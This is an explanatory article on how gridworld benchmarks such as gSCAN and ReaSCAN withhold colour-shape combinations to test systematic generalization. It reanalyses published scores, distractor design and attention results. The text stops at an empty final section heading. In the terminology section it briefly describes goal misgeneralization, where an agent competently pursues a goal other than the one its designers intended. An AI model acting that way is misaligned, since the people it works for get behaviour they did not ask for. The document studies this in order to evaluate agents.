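# Held-out attribute combinations in tests of instruction-following agents

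## What is a held-out attribute combination, and what is it meant to test?

A held-out attribute combination is a pair of properties, such as yellow and square, that test designers keep from appearing together in an agent's training. The agent sees yellow objects and square objects during training, but it sees no yellow squares until the test. Researchers mostly run these tests on agents that follow written instructions in a gridworld, a small simulated board of cells where the agent turns, walks and moves objects. They want to know whether the agent learned "yellow" and "square" as separate concepts that it can combine in new ways, or learned something narrower that was enough for training.

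An agent's training environment might contain objects in three colours and three shapes. The agent gets commands such as "walk to the red circle" for eight of the nine colour-shape pairings, and learns to reach the right object every time.

| | Circle | Square | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | trained | trained | trained |
| Blue | trained | trained | trained |
| Yellow | trained | held out | trained |

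An experiment with images in *Complexity Induction* (2026) has almost this layout: three shapes by four colours, with two of the twelve cells withheld.

Now the command is "walk to the yellow square", and the board has a yellow square, a yellow circle and a red square. Here is what four different learners would do.

| What the learner took from training | Where it goes | Success over many such boards |
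|---|---|---|
| How to combine colour and shape | The yellow square | 100% |
| A list of eight whole combinations | Anywhere, since the list has no entry for this command | About 33%, if it guesses evenly |
| Colour only | Either yellow object | 50% |
| Shape only | Either square | 50% |

The 33% score is a simplifying assumption. Training doesn't determine what the list-keeper does with a command that is not on its list, and a real network might well favour the stored entry most similar to that command. The scores also depend on the board. If a single blue cylinder replaced the yellow circle and the red square, the learners that use only colour or only shape would score 100% too. For the same reason, training could have failed to expose these learners if the training boards never held a second object of the right colour or shape.

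So a perfect record on the eight trained cells can be compatible with all four learners, and the data alone don't determine the answer for the ninth, which therefore measures whatever the learner adds to its data. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove a similar theorem about scenes made of related objects. Without further assumptions, data on seen combinations of objects cannot determine even the plain statistics of an unseen one. In their traffic example, one rule makes a car brake if any signal controlling it shows "walk", and another makes it brake if an odd number of them do. The two rules produce the same data as long as no car has more than one signal, but they can differ once a car has two. The theorem is about objects and relations, so it is only an analogy for colours and shapes, but I think it is the right one.

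### Terms

An *attribute* is a property that takes one of several values, such as colour, shape, size or the direction from the agent to an object. Yellow is a value of colour. A *split* divides examples into a training set and a test set by a stated rule, such as "every command that sends the agent to a yellow square goes into the test set". A *held-out combination* is a pairing of values that never appears in a stated role during training, although each value appears in training in other pairings. For example, a yellow square may never be the agent's target in training but still appear on the board as scenery. *Systematic generalization* means handling new combinations of parts that the agent learned in other combinations, as the first learner in the table does.

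There is a formal version. Write G for the attribute values that matter to the task. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, require that training and test have no combination in common:

supp P_train(G) ∩ supp P_test(G) = ∅

where "supp" is the set of combinations with a probability above zero. They point out that this leaves a good deal open once there are three attributes. Add size to the grid. A designer could withhold only the small yellow square, or every yellow square. In the former case the agent has trained on large yellow squares, and a learner that has fused colour and shape into one stored unit can still succeed, by joining that unit to "small". Withhold every yellow square and the unit does not exist. Across more than 5,000 training runs of image-recognition models, almost every model was perfect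 on trained combinations and none coped with attribute values it had never seen. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of values a test item shared with its nearest neighbour in training.

An instruction is *grounded* when carrying it out correctly depends on the state of a world the agent observes. For example, "Walk to the yellow square" requires different steps on different boards. The *target* is the object the instruction tells the agent to reach or move, and a *distractor* is any other object the agent could mistake for it, such as a yellow circle when the target is a yellow square. *Attribute binding* means treating two values as belonging to the same object. An agent that lacks it may respond to a red circle beside a blue square as if a red square were there, because the board contains something red and something square.

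*Exact match* is the share of test examples in which the whole predicted action sequence is correct, so one wrong turn in a ten-step walk makes the example a failure. *Target identification* is picking out the right object, whether or not the agent then produces the actions that reach it. An agent that identifies the yellow square but walks past it scores zero on exact match, as does an agent that heads for the red square. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of levels. Two agents trained on the same boards with different seeds can behave the same way on all eight trained cells but differently on the ninth, held-out cell.

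The remaining terms concern an agent's goals when no instruction tells it what to do. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching a yellow square, on boards where nothing else is yellow or square. "Reach the yellow thing", "reach the square" and "reach the yellow square" are all *candidate goals*, meaning goals consistent with everything that earned reward in training. A *conflict test* puts attributes that always occurred together in training on different objects, such as a yellow circle in one corner and a red square in another. If the designer wanted the agent to reach squares and it goes straight to the yellow circle, this is *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation.

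### Withholding the phrase, the role or the object

"The agent never trained on yellow squares" can mean three different things, and reports of results do not always make it easy to tell which is meant.

A designer can withhold the phrase that names a combination while keeping the object itself in training. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) did this in one split of gSCAN, a gridworld test they introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. Yellow squares are the agent's target 16,725 times in the training data, but the commands only ever call them "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". At test time, the agent has to connect a new description to a kind of object it has often walked to, which is mostly a matter of language.

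A designer can also include a combination in training but never make it the target. In another gSCAN split, red squares appear on the training boards but are never the target, so the agent can see them but gets no feedback on approaching one. The split tests whether the agent can act on a kind of object it has only seen in the background. Because a gSCAN command refers to a single object, the phrase "red square" never appears in training either. In a richer language, the phrase could appear without the red square being the target, because a command can mention one just to say where the target is. ReaSCAN, a later gridworld test with relative clauses in its commands, therefore excludes red squares from any position in the command, according to the list of its splits in *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2025).

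The held-out combination can also be an object that appears in no training scene. The best-known case comes from *CLEVR* (2016), a collection of computer-drawn scenes with questions about them. In its training scenes, every cube is gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. In the test scenes, the two shapes swap colour sets. On questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder, the strongest model fell from 85% to 51%, but on questions about what the same objects were made of, it fell only from 90% to 81%. The model could handle a red cube in general, but it had learned to infer colour partly from shape. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Kamali and colleagues report 99.6% on the trained colour sets and 78.8% on the swapped ones for their own system, the best of the three they compare, though these figures cover all questions and so are not directly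 comparable with the older ones.

Withholding an object is the strictest condition, because it also withholds the role and, where commands refer only to things on the board, the phrase. It is also the hardest to interpret, since a failure may start in perception, before language or action is involved. Withholding more does not always make the task harder for the agent. One of the two methods that Ruis and colleagues tried did much better with the role withheld than with only the phrase withheld.

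### Where the idea comes from

The argument behind these tests dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily understand one and not the other, because one can learn any entry without the rest, but real speakers never do. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that sentences, and the thoughts they express, consist of parts that make the same contribution wherever they occur, and that the neural networks of the day gave no reason to expect this. They thought animal minds were generally systematic too, and were ready to bet that it is uncommon for an animal to be able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but not the reverse. They allowed for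 exceptions, such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may perceive as an unanalysed whole.

The phrase-book speaker is the list-keeping learner from the grid. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument requires more than getting the ninth cell right. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of four entries handles this language perfectly, and is probably the most efficient way to do so, but it cannot explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning benchmarks measure systematic behaviour, while Fodor and Pylyshyn were talking about systematic representations, and that a model can produce the behaviour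 through a shortcut.

They also revive a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words when each word has already occurred in the same position in training. Strong systematicity is the ability to handle words in positions they never occupied in training. The yellow square requires only weak systematicity, since "yellow" has filled the colour slot before and "square" the shape slot. Vegner and colleagues make the same point about tests that recombine visual attributes. Such tests check a fairly basic ability, so passing one does not show anything close to the human ability.

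Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) turned the argument into a benchmark for the recurrent networks of that time. The benchmark, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turn left, turn left, jump. In the central experiment, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every construction, and the network then had to carry out commands like "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right. With "turn left" in place of "jump", the best score was 90.3%, apparently because training still included the left-turn action in context, within commands such as "walk left". Even then the errors were peculiar, and one network could execute "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

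Researchers questioned almost at once whether SCAN measures what it was built to measure. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply that Baroni himself co-authored, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. The wider debate continues. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported human-like systematicity in a network trained on many small artificial languages, but Goodale and Mascarenhas found that this network struggles with rules even slightly unlike those it trained on. For large language models, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes the evidence as more positive, with problems remaining. Outsiders rarely know what was in these models' training data, so they cannot say that a combination was held out. Small worlds with a purpose-built training set avoid this problem.

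SCAN has no world, so a command always maps to the same actions, and a learner can treat the task as translating one string of symbols into another. When commands are carried out on a board, the correct actions also depend on what is there. For example, the same circle can be "the small circle" or "the large circle", depending on the size of the circles around it. A world also lets the designer withhold a role, an object or a direction, whereas SCAN only allowed strings to be withheld. The experimenter can also check which object the agent was heading for, separately from whether it got there. However, the agent can fail in more ways, some of which have nothing to do with combining attributes.

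### The control

A low score on the held-out combination is not evidence about systematicity if the agent is bad at the whole task. Every such test therefore also needs a *random split*, which assigns examples to training or test by chance, and the same agent must succeed on it. On SCAN's random split, the simplest recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tried scored below 1.5%, so their results on "jump" could not be evidence about systematicity. The best network scored 99.8% on the random split, so its sharp drop on "jump" is evidence about systematicity.

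In gSCAN, the control is fairly easy. Every command in the random test set also occurs in training, with more than 170 different boards, and only the board is new. The baseline agent of Ruis and colleagues produced the exact action sequence in 97.69% of 19,282 such cases, averaged over three training runs. This shows that the agent can read the commands, find objects and walk to them, but not that the held-out examples are otherwise just as easy. If they required longer walks or had more crowded boards, part of any drop in accuracy would be due to that.

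The test scenes in *CLEVR* include a tighter control. Spheres come in all eight colours in both training and testing, so questions about them should be no harder after the swap. The models answered questions about the spheres' colour about as well as before, and their accuracy dropped only for cubes and cylinders, the shapes whose colours had changed.

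## How does gSCAN hold out combinations, and how did the first models do?

gSCAN, short for grounded SCAN, moves SCAN-like commands onto a board. A single training set withholds several combinations at once, and each has its own test set, so one trained agent can take all but one of the tests. The exception, on longer action sequences, needs separate training.

### The board and the commands

The board has six rows and six columns. Each object has one of four colours (red, green, blue, yellow), one of three shapes (circle, square, cylinder) and one of four sizes, numbered 1 to 4. Objects of size 1 or 2 are light, and those of size 3 or 4 are heavy. Moving a light object by one cell takes one "push" or "pull" action, and moving a heavy one takes two. The agent can also walk one cell forward, stay put, or turn left or right.

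Instead of a picture, the agent gets 16 numbers for each cell: four for colour, three for shape, four for size, and five for whether the agent is there and which way it faces. A red square of size 2 has a 1 in the slots for "red", "square" and "size 2", and a 0 in the other object slots. A failure is therefore unlikely to start in perception, because the input already lists colour and shape separately and the agent only has to learn to use them separately.

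A command consists of a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description of the target, and sometimes an adverb such as "cautiously". The description always names a shape and can add a colour, a size word ("small" or "big") or both. That makes 675 possible commands. "Push" means to keep pushing the object until it meets the wall or another object.

Ruis and colleagues built the examples by going through every kind of object that fits a description ("the yellow square" fits four, one for each size), every direction from the agent to the target, and every distance between them. They then chose random positions that matched the direction and distance, and added distractors according to the form of the description.

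| Description | Distractors | Objects on the board | Chance of picking the target at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the square" | One object of another shape | 2 | 50% |
| "the red square" | Five objects, each with a different colour-shape pairing | 6 | 16.67% |
| "the small square" or "the small red square" | A larger object that fits the rest of the description, plus ten others | 12 | 8.33% |

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) point out in *ReaSCAN* that the chance score therefore depends on the wording of the command. They also criticise most of the distractors as irrelevant to the task.

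The training set has 367,933 examples, each with a command, a board and the one correct sequence of actions. Only one sequence is correct because the agent must normally cover the horizontal distance before the vertical. An agent that walks down and then across reaches the object but scores zero on exact match. The agent learns to reproduce the given sequences through supervised learning, with no reward and no practice on the board. At test time it sees the starting position and writes out the whole sequence.

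### Four held-out combinations

Four of the splits concern the attributes of objects. The others withhold a direction (D) or uses of an adverb (G and H).

| Split | Withheld from training | Related examples in training | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Commands that call a yellow square yellow | Yellow squares as targets, described by shape and size only | 18,718 |
| C | Red squares as targets, whatever the description | Red squares as distractors, other red targets, other square targets | 37,436 |
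| E | Commands that call a size-2 circle "small" | The same circles as "the green circle" or "the big circle" (29,966 examples) | 16,808 |
| F | Pushing a size-3 square | Pulling such squares (7,656 examples), pushing circles and cylinders of that size (32,738) | 11,460 |

Split E tests whether an agent treats size as relative, since which circle is "the small circle" depends on the other circles on the board. In training, the circle that a command calls small always has size 1 or size 3, because size 2 is withheld and a size-4 circle can never be the smaller one. An agent could therefore learn that "small" means size 1 or 3 and make no mistakes in training. At test time it has to choose between a size-2 circle and larger ones. If one of those has size 3, that rule could lead the agent to the wrong circle, while an agent that had learned to compare sizes would choose correctly.

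In split F, the agent has often walked to size-3 squares and pulled them, so it can find its target as usual, and only the number of pushes is new.

In three of these four splits, the walks are about as long as in the random split. *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) reports that correct sequences average 13.3 actions in the random split, 14.0 in B, 14.1 in C and 13.3 in E, so longer walks cannot explain a large drop on these three. Split F averages 16.5, which if anything makes it harder.

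### The baseline and GECA

The baseline of Ruis and colleagues combines standard parts. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network that reads or writes a sequence one item at a time, turns each word of the command into a vector. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the board, does the same for each cell. A second LSTM then writes the actions one by one. Before each action it computes a set of weights over the words and, using the result, another set over the 36 cells. These weights are called *attention*. They add up to one, and they determine how much each cell contributes to the choice of the next action. The probability of a whole sequence y, given the command and board x, is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

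p(y | x) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Training raises this probability for the correct sequences over 200,000 steps of 200 examples each. Nothing in the design ties the word "red" to the slot for red. The network has to learn that link from examples, and it could instead learn "red circle" as a single unit.

The second method, GECA, keeps the network and changes its training data. Andreas (2019) proposed it in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* as a crude but general way to make new examples from old ones. If two fragments occur in the same surroundings in the data, GECA can replace one with the other elsewhere. From "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat daxed", it makes "the wug daxed", but not "the sang daxed", because "cat" and "sang" never occur in the same surroundings. On SCAN's "jump" test, adding GECA's 395 examples to the original 12,620 raised a network's accuracy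 from 0% to 87%.

For gSCAN, Ruis and colleagues applied GECA to the command together with a list of the target's attributes. "Walk to a red circle" can become "walk to a red square", with a red square replacing the circle in the same cell. The actions stay the same because the route has not changed.

### The scores

The table gives exact match in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

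| Split | Baseline | GECA |
|---|---|---|
| A: random | 97.69 ± 0.22 | 87.6 ± 1.19 |
| B: yellow squares | 54.96 ± 39.39 | 34.92 ± 39.30 |
| C: red squares | 23.51 ± 21.82 | 78.77 ± 6.63 |
| E: "small" circles of size 2 | 35.02 ± 2.35 | 33.19 ± 3.69 |
| F: pushing size-3 squares | 92.52 ± 6.75 | 85.99 ± 0.85 |

GECA lowers the score on the random split by ten points. Ruis and colleagues attribute this to swaps that are invalid in gSCAN, where replacing one verb or adverb with another always changes the correct actions.

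Both methods pass split F. On "push" commands in the random split, the baseline scored 96.64% and GECA 86.72%, so withholding the combination lowered accuracy by about four points for the baseline and less than one for GECA. I wouldn't read much into this, though, because the number of pushes depends on size alone. A network that has learned "size 3, push twice" from circles and cylinders gets the squares right by ignoring their shape, so it does not have to combine anything.

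On split E, when the command also named the circle's colour, the baseline scored 53.00% and GECA 47.51%. Boards for such commands contain exactly two circles of the named colour, so these scores would be expected from an agent that finds the right colour and shape and then picks one of the two at random. Ruis and colleagues draw the same conclusion. It seems the agents could combine a colour with a shape when they had trained on that pairing, but had not learned "small" as a comparison.

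The average for split B is a poor description of the individual agents. The three runs had a mean of 54.96% and a standard deviation of 39.39, so at least one must have scored above 77% and at least one below 33%. The runs shared their network design and training data, and presumably differed only in the seed. Chance differences in training, rather than the data, therefore determined what an agent would do with "the yellow square".

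The comparison between B and C is shaky for the same reason. Spilsbury and colleagues list different figures for the same baseline, 30.05 ± 26.76 on B and 29.79 ± 17.70 on C. These look like results from a new set of runs, possibly those in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (Ruis and Lake, 2022), which used the same network as its baseline. Yellow squares seemed much easier than red ones in the original runs, but the newer figures for the two are nearly the same.

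All these scores are now out of date. A transformer in Qiu, Hu and colleagues' *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021) scored above 99% on B, C, E and F. Spilsbury and colleagues note that the GECA figures may also be out of date, since they come from a recurrent network. The early results are still useful for understanding what goes wrong when a model fails on a held-out combination.

### Why GECA helped with red squares but not yellow ones

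In the supplement to their paper, Ruis and colleagues count how often some kinds of object were the target before and after GECA changed the training data, and how often the command named the target's colour.

| Target | Examples, original data | Examples, after GECA | Colour named, original data | Colour named, after GECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 0 | 83,887 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow squares | 16,725 | 10,936 | 0 | 0 |
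| Blue squares | 33,250 | 16,481 | 16,630 | 5,601 |
| Red circles | 33,670 | 16,854 | 16,816 | 0 |

After augmentation, red squares were the target in 83,887 of 377,933 training examples, more than a fifth, so split C no longer tested a combination the agent had never had as a target. GECA's 78.77% is therefore good evidence that swapping fragments can fill this gap in the data, but much weaker evidence that the network can generalize to targets missing from its training data.

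Split B holds out commands that call yellow squares yellow. In the main text, Ruis and colleagues suggest that GECA produced too few new commands with "yellow" to make a difference, but none of those commands referred to yellow squares. GECA also cut the number of yellow-square targets by about a third.

The counts explain the results so far, but not the difference between GECA's scores on red and yellow squares. No command in the augmented data called a red square red. In effect, GECA had turned split C into another split B, with an object that is often the target but never described by its colour. It had also removed every command that named a red circle by its colour. Yet GECA scored 97.95% on "the red square" and averaged only 34.92% on yellow squares.

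I suspect the number of red squares made the difference. So many training targets were red squares that the network may have learned to favour them whenever a command contained "square". A board for "the red square" has only one red square, so this tendency would be enough to find the target. When the command includes a size word, the board has a second red square, and GECA's score falls to about 78%. Yellow squares made up less than 3% of the targets, too few to create such a tendency. This is conjecture, but it fits the counts better than the idea that the network learned to combine colour words with "square", because in that case it would have done better on yellow squares.

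### Red squares, phrase by phrase

In split C, a command can refer to the red square in six ways. Ruis and colleagues report scores for each phrase and compare them with those of an agent that picks an object at random and walks to it without error.

| Phrase | Chance | Baseline | GECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red square" | 16.67 | 8.48 ± 0.90 | 97.95 ± 0.14 |
| "small red square" | 8.33 | 13.09 ± 14.07 | 78.64 ± 1.10 |
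| "big red square" | 8.33 | 11.03 ± 10.29 | 77.88 ± 0.95 |
| "square" | 50 | 52.92 ± 36.81 | 95.09 ± 7.42 |
| "small square" | 8.33 | 27.13 ± 41.38 | 66.26 ± 13.60 |
| "big square" | 8.33 | 22.96 ± 32.20 | 68.09 ± 20.90 |

The baseline's score on "red square" is about half of what random choice would give, and the small spread means that all three runs had similar scores. The score is also far below what an agent would get by using only one of the two attributes. Given how the boards are generated, an agent that went to any red object would be right about 61% of the time, and one that went to any square would be right about 48% of the time.

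The agent may have learned that red squares are never targets. This rule would fit all the training data, since red squares appeared on many boards and walking to one was never correct. If so, the agent represented the combination well enough to avoid it, and the low score would not reflect a failure to combine red and square.

The other rows weaken this inference. The baseline's average is above chance on "small red square" and "big red square", and an agent that avoided red squares would not score above chance on either. Those averages are also uncertain, because the spreads are so large that at least one of the three runs must have been below chance on each phrase.

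The row for "small square" is more informative, because it shows that one of the three agents usually walked to a red square when the command called it "the small square". Three scores can only have a mean of 27.13 and a standard deviation of 41.38 if one is about 75% and the other two average about 3%. The agent that scored about 75% cannot have scored more than about 10% on "the red square", so its failure there came from something about the word "red" rather than a general avoidance of red squares.

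One simple explanation could be that the network took "red" as a cue for circles and cylinders, since the word came before only those shapes in training. More generally, an agent that goes to whatever most resembles a target from training would pick a red circle or a blue square, and nearly every board for "the red square" has another red object or another square. Such an agent would score below chance without having learned anything about red squares. The other two agents may still have avoided red squares, since their 3% on "the small square" is also below chance. The averages alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

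### Did the agent find the right object?

To check whether the failures came from choosing the wrong object, Ruis and colleagues looked at which cell received the most attention, averaged over the steps of a sequence. It was the target's cell in 94% of all examples in the random split. For the held-out splits they report the share among errors only, which was 0.08% in B, 4% in E and 47% in C. They conclude that the agent failed to identify the target in both B and C.

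If every error came from choosing the wrong object, the network should almost never attend most to the target when it fails. The figures for B and E fit this, but in nearly half of its errors on red squares (C), the network attended most to the correct object and still wrote a wrong sequence. For this reason, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) argue in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* that the attention results do not match the conclusion drawn from them.

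I think the objection is right about C. Attention may be a poor guide to which object the agent is heading for, in which case the 0.08% for B is much weaker evidence too. Or the agent may often have found the red square but then produced the wrong actions. This could happen because attention gives the LSTM that writes the actions a weighted mix of cell vectors, which can carry an object's colour and shape as well as its position. When the target is a red square, the LSTM gets a mix that it never had to act on in training. Yellow squares and size-2 circles had both been targets in training, which would explain why only C has such a high figure.

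Sikarwar and colleagues told a transformer where the target was, and it scored between 99.9% and 100% on splits B, C, E and F. But the same kind of transformer already scored at least 99.8% on these splits without the hint, so the hint could barely improve its score. Giving the target's location to the original LSTM baseline would be a better test. If its score on red squares then rose to its score on the random split, the problem was in finding the squares.

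## When does success show that an agent combined the attributes?

A score on a held-out combination is evidence that an agent combined two attributes only if using just one of them would have earned a lower score. If a board has a single yellow object, an agent can find "the yellow square" without knowing what a square is. Wu and colleagues found that gSCAN has many such boards, and designed ReaSCAN so that misreading a command would usually lead to the wrong object. One of ReaSCAN's own tests had the reverse problem, because models failed it by following a reading that fitted everything in their training data.

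### What an agent can ignore in gSCAN

All the descriptive words in a gSCAN command refer to the same object. Shuffling the words of "walk to the red square cautiously" therefore loses no information, and a model that treats the command as an unordered bag of words can in principle solve every example. This means gSCAN tests attribute binding on the board but not in the command. In SCAN, word order does matter, because after shuffling "walk twice and jump thrice" nobody can tell which action to do three times.

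Shuffling, recolouring or reshaping the objects other than the target leaves the correct actions unchanged, as long as no second object fits the command. Wu and colleagues counted how often an agent needs both colour and shape to find the target in the yellow-square test.

| What is enough to identify the target | Share of test examples |
|---|---|
| Only colour and shape together | 62.7% |
| Colour, but not shape | 25.2% |
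| Shape, but not colour | 10.6% |
| Either one | 1.4% |

For red squares, the share that requires both is 62.5%. These shares follow from the way gSCAN picks distractors. For "the yellow square", the generator draws five of the other eleven colour-shape pairings at random, and only two of the eleven are yellow. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, the chance that the board has no other yellow object is

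C(9, 5) / C(11, 5) = 126 / 462 ≈ 27%

which is close to the measured 26.6% (25.2% plus 1.4%).

The same figures give the score of an agent that ignores shape. Assume that it understands colours and size words, walks without error, and picks evenly among the objects that fit. It always succeeds in the 26.6% of examples where colour is enough. In the other 73.3%, at least one more yellow object competes with the target. If the distractors are a random draw, three-quarters of these boards have one competitor and the rest have two, so the agent is right about 46% of the time (¾ × ½ + ¼ × ⅓). Its overall score is

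26.6% + 73.3% × 0.458 ≈ 60%

The gSCAN baseline averaged 54.96% on this test, so an agent with no idea of shape would have beaten it.

The criticism matters most for middling scores. A score of 60% could come from an agent that uses both attributes but often makes mistakes, or from one that uses colour alone. Transformers later scored above 99%, which is only possible for an agent that uses both attributes in almost all the examples that require both. Wu and colleagues call the two tests unsuitable for investigating linguistic compositionality, which seems too strong for scores that high.

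Researchers could also fix much of the problem without new boards by scoring only the examples that require both attributes. An agent that ignores shape can expect at most 50% on those. In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) did something similar with RefCOCOg, a set of photographs with descriptions of objects in them. In a human study, they found that word order was unnecessary in 83.7% of the test items. They then separated out the items that require it and estimated that existing models were 12% to 23% worse than their published results suggested.

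### Distractors for each misreading

ReaSCAN keeps gSCAN's simple commands and adds relative clauses. The target can be in the same row or column as another object, have the same colour, shape or size, or be inside a box. Commands have up to two such clauses, and the boards have up to 16 objects. A program checks that exactly one object fits the command before accepting a board.

Wu and colleagues add three kinds of distractor. One kind would be the target if a single attribute in the command were different. Another would be the target if two objects in the command swapped attributes. The third satisfies one clause but not the other. If the generator cannot make one of these kinds for a given command and board, it adds random objects.

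Here is a small board made up for illustration, with the command "walk to the green circle that is in the same row as a blue square and in the same column as a red cylinder".

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | green circle A | yellow circle B | green circle C | blue square | |
| Row 2 | | red square | | | green circle E |
| Row 3 | green circle D | | | | |
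| Row 4 | red cylinder | | agent | | |
| Row 5 | | red cylinder | | | blue cylinder |

The target is A. Each misreading below leaves a different set of objects to choose from.

| Misreading | Objects that fit | How the distractor was made |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores "green" | A and B | One attribute changed |
| Ignores the clause about the column | A and C | One relation broken |
| Ignores the clause about the row | A and D | One relation broken |
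| Knows the words but not their order | A and E | Colours of the square and the cylinder swapped |
| Ignores "circle" | A only | No such distractor on this board |

An agent with one of the first four misreadings still has an even chance of reaching A, so a single success is weak evidence that an agent combined the attributes. Over many such boards, an agent with one of these misreadings would get about half right, and its errors would show what it had misread. If it kept going to D, for example, it was probably ignoring the row clause. Errors at E are less specific, because E also fits if the agent ignores the colours of the square and the cylinder.

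The last line of the table shows a limitation of ReaSCAN. Covering every misreading of a two-clause command could take more than 600 distractors, so the generator includes only a selection. Almost every board for a command with a relative clause has distractors that break a relation, but only about 60% of boards for two-clause commands have a distractor made by changing an attribute. On some of the others, a random object happens to serve the same purpose. On the rest, an agent may be able to ignore a colour or shape word and still succeed.

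To measure how much the designed distractors matter, Wu and colleagues regenerated the two-clause examples with only random distractors. They tested the LSTM-based gSCAN baseline and a graph network that Gao, Huang and Mooney built for gSCAN in 2020. The graph network represents each object as a node and passes information between nodes before an LSTM generates the actions.

| Distractors on two-clause boards | LSTM baseline | Graph network |
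|---|---|---|
| Designed | 52.77 ± 14.6 | 96.85 ± 0.75 |
| Random | 89.81 ± 0.60 | 97.97 ± 0.48 |

The LSTM scores 37 points higher when the distractors are random, although the commands have the same form in both rows. A test with only random distractors would have shown a gap of only eight points between the two models. Each model was trained and tested on the same kind of board, so the result doesn't show whether the LSTM learned a shortcut from the easier random boards or learned the clauses properly and then had an easier test. Testing the LSTM trained on random boards on the designed ones would distinguish these explanations.

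### ReaSCAN's held-out combinations

The A splits withhold combinations of attributes within one object, the B splits withhold combinations of objects or relations, and the C splits withhold sentence structures. All scores are exact-match percentages.

| Split | Withheld from training | LSTM baseline | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 79.04 | 98.96 |
| A1 | Commands containing "yellow square" | 50.36 | 92.25 |
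| A2 | Red squares as the target or anywhere in the command | 14.65 | 42.05 |
| A3 | Commands containing "small cylinder", with or without a colour | 50.98 | 87.46 |
| B1 | Certain pairs of objects together, such as a small red circle and a big blue square | 52.17 | 69.74 |
| B2 | "Same size as" and "inside of" in one command | 39.41 | 52.80 |
| C1 | Commands with a third clause, joined by "and" | 49.68 | 57.01 |
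| C2 | Commands whose second clause begins with "that is" instead of "and" | 25.74 | 22.07 |

The LSTM fails a fifth of the random test, so its scores on the other splits partly reflect trouble with relative clauses in general. The graph network is nearly perfect on the random test, so its drops on the other splits are more informative. It loses about 7 points on A1 and 12 on A3, but 57 on A2. It combines familiar words in a new phrase fairly easily but struggles to walk to a kind of object that has never been a target.

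However, A2 has the same possible confound as gSCAN's red-square test: a model may learn to avoid red squares, which are distractors in 266,164 training examples. Sikarwar and colleagues found good evidence for this in a simpler task, in which a small transformer only has to point to the target's cell. The transformer could find red circles, which were absent from training, but did much worse on green squares, which appeared in training only as distractors. When they removed about 75% of the green-square distractors from training, its accuracy on green squares rose to 100%.

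In ReaSCAN, a transformer trained on boards without red squares did better on A2 than one trained on the full data, despite having less than half as many examples. So a low score on A2 may reflect learned avoidance of red squares as well as an inability to combine the two attributes.

B2's input is flawed because ReaSCAN adds together the numbers for an object and a box when the object sits in the box's top left corner. A small red circle in the corner of a big blue box then gives the same sum of colours and sizes as a big blue circle in the corner of a small red box, so no model can tell from that cell which colour belongs to which object. When Sikarwar and colleagues gave boxes their own slots for colour and size, their transformer's score on B2 rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. The original B2 scores therefore probably understate the models' ability to combine relations.

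### Telling identical objects apart by direction

Qiu and colleagues also added a second object to gSCAN's commands, as in "walk to a blue square north of a red circle". The relation between the objects is either "next to" or one of eight compass directions. The distractors are copies of the target with the same size, shape and colour, so an agent that understands the target's attributes but ignores the relation can't tell the target from its copies.

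A copy may have its own reference object. If the relation is "next to", the copy must not be near the target's reference object, and its own reference object must be of a different kind. If the relation is a direction, the copy's reference object can look the same as the target's, but the copy must be on a different side of it. For example, a board could have one blue square north of a red circle and an identical square east of another red circle.

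The data comprise about 260,000 examples with some 32,000 different instructions. Besides a random test (I), there are five held-out splits:

- II withholds red squares as either the target or the reference object.
- III withholds the pairing of green squares with blue circles.
- IV withholds yellow squares as the target.
- V withholds targets north of their reference object.
- VI withholds targets south-west of their reference object.

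Split VI differs from gSCAN's own direction split, in which the target is south-west of the agent. In split VI, the direction helps to identify the object, and the agent may have to move in any direction to reach it. Training includes "south", "west" and "south east", so the agent should be able to work out "south west".

The copies make the relation necessary for finding the target, but an agent may not need both halves of "south west". Suppose a board has one copy, with its own reference object, and each of the seven other directions is equally likely. An agent that understands "south" but not "west" could mistake the copy for the target only if the copy is south or south-east of its reference object. It would then guess right half the time, so it would find the target in six cases out of seven, or about 86%. The gSCAN baseline scored 81.84% on split VI and 86.48% on the random test. The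 split VI score is too high for an agent that ignores the relation, but it doesn't prove that the baseline combined "south" with "west". The test would be much stricter if every board had one copy directly south of its reference object and another directly west of its own.

### The same problem in photographs and robots

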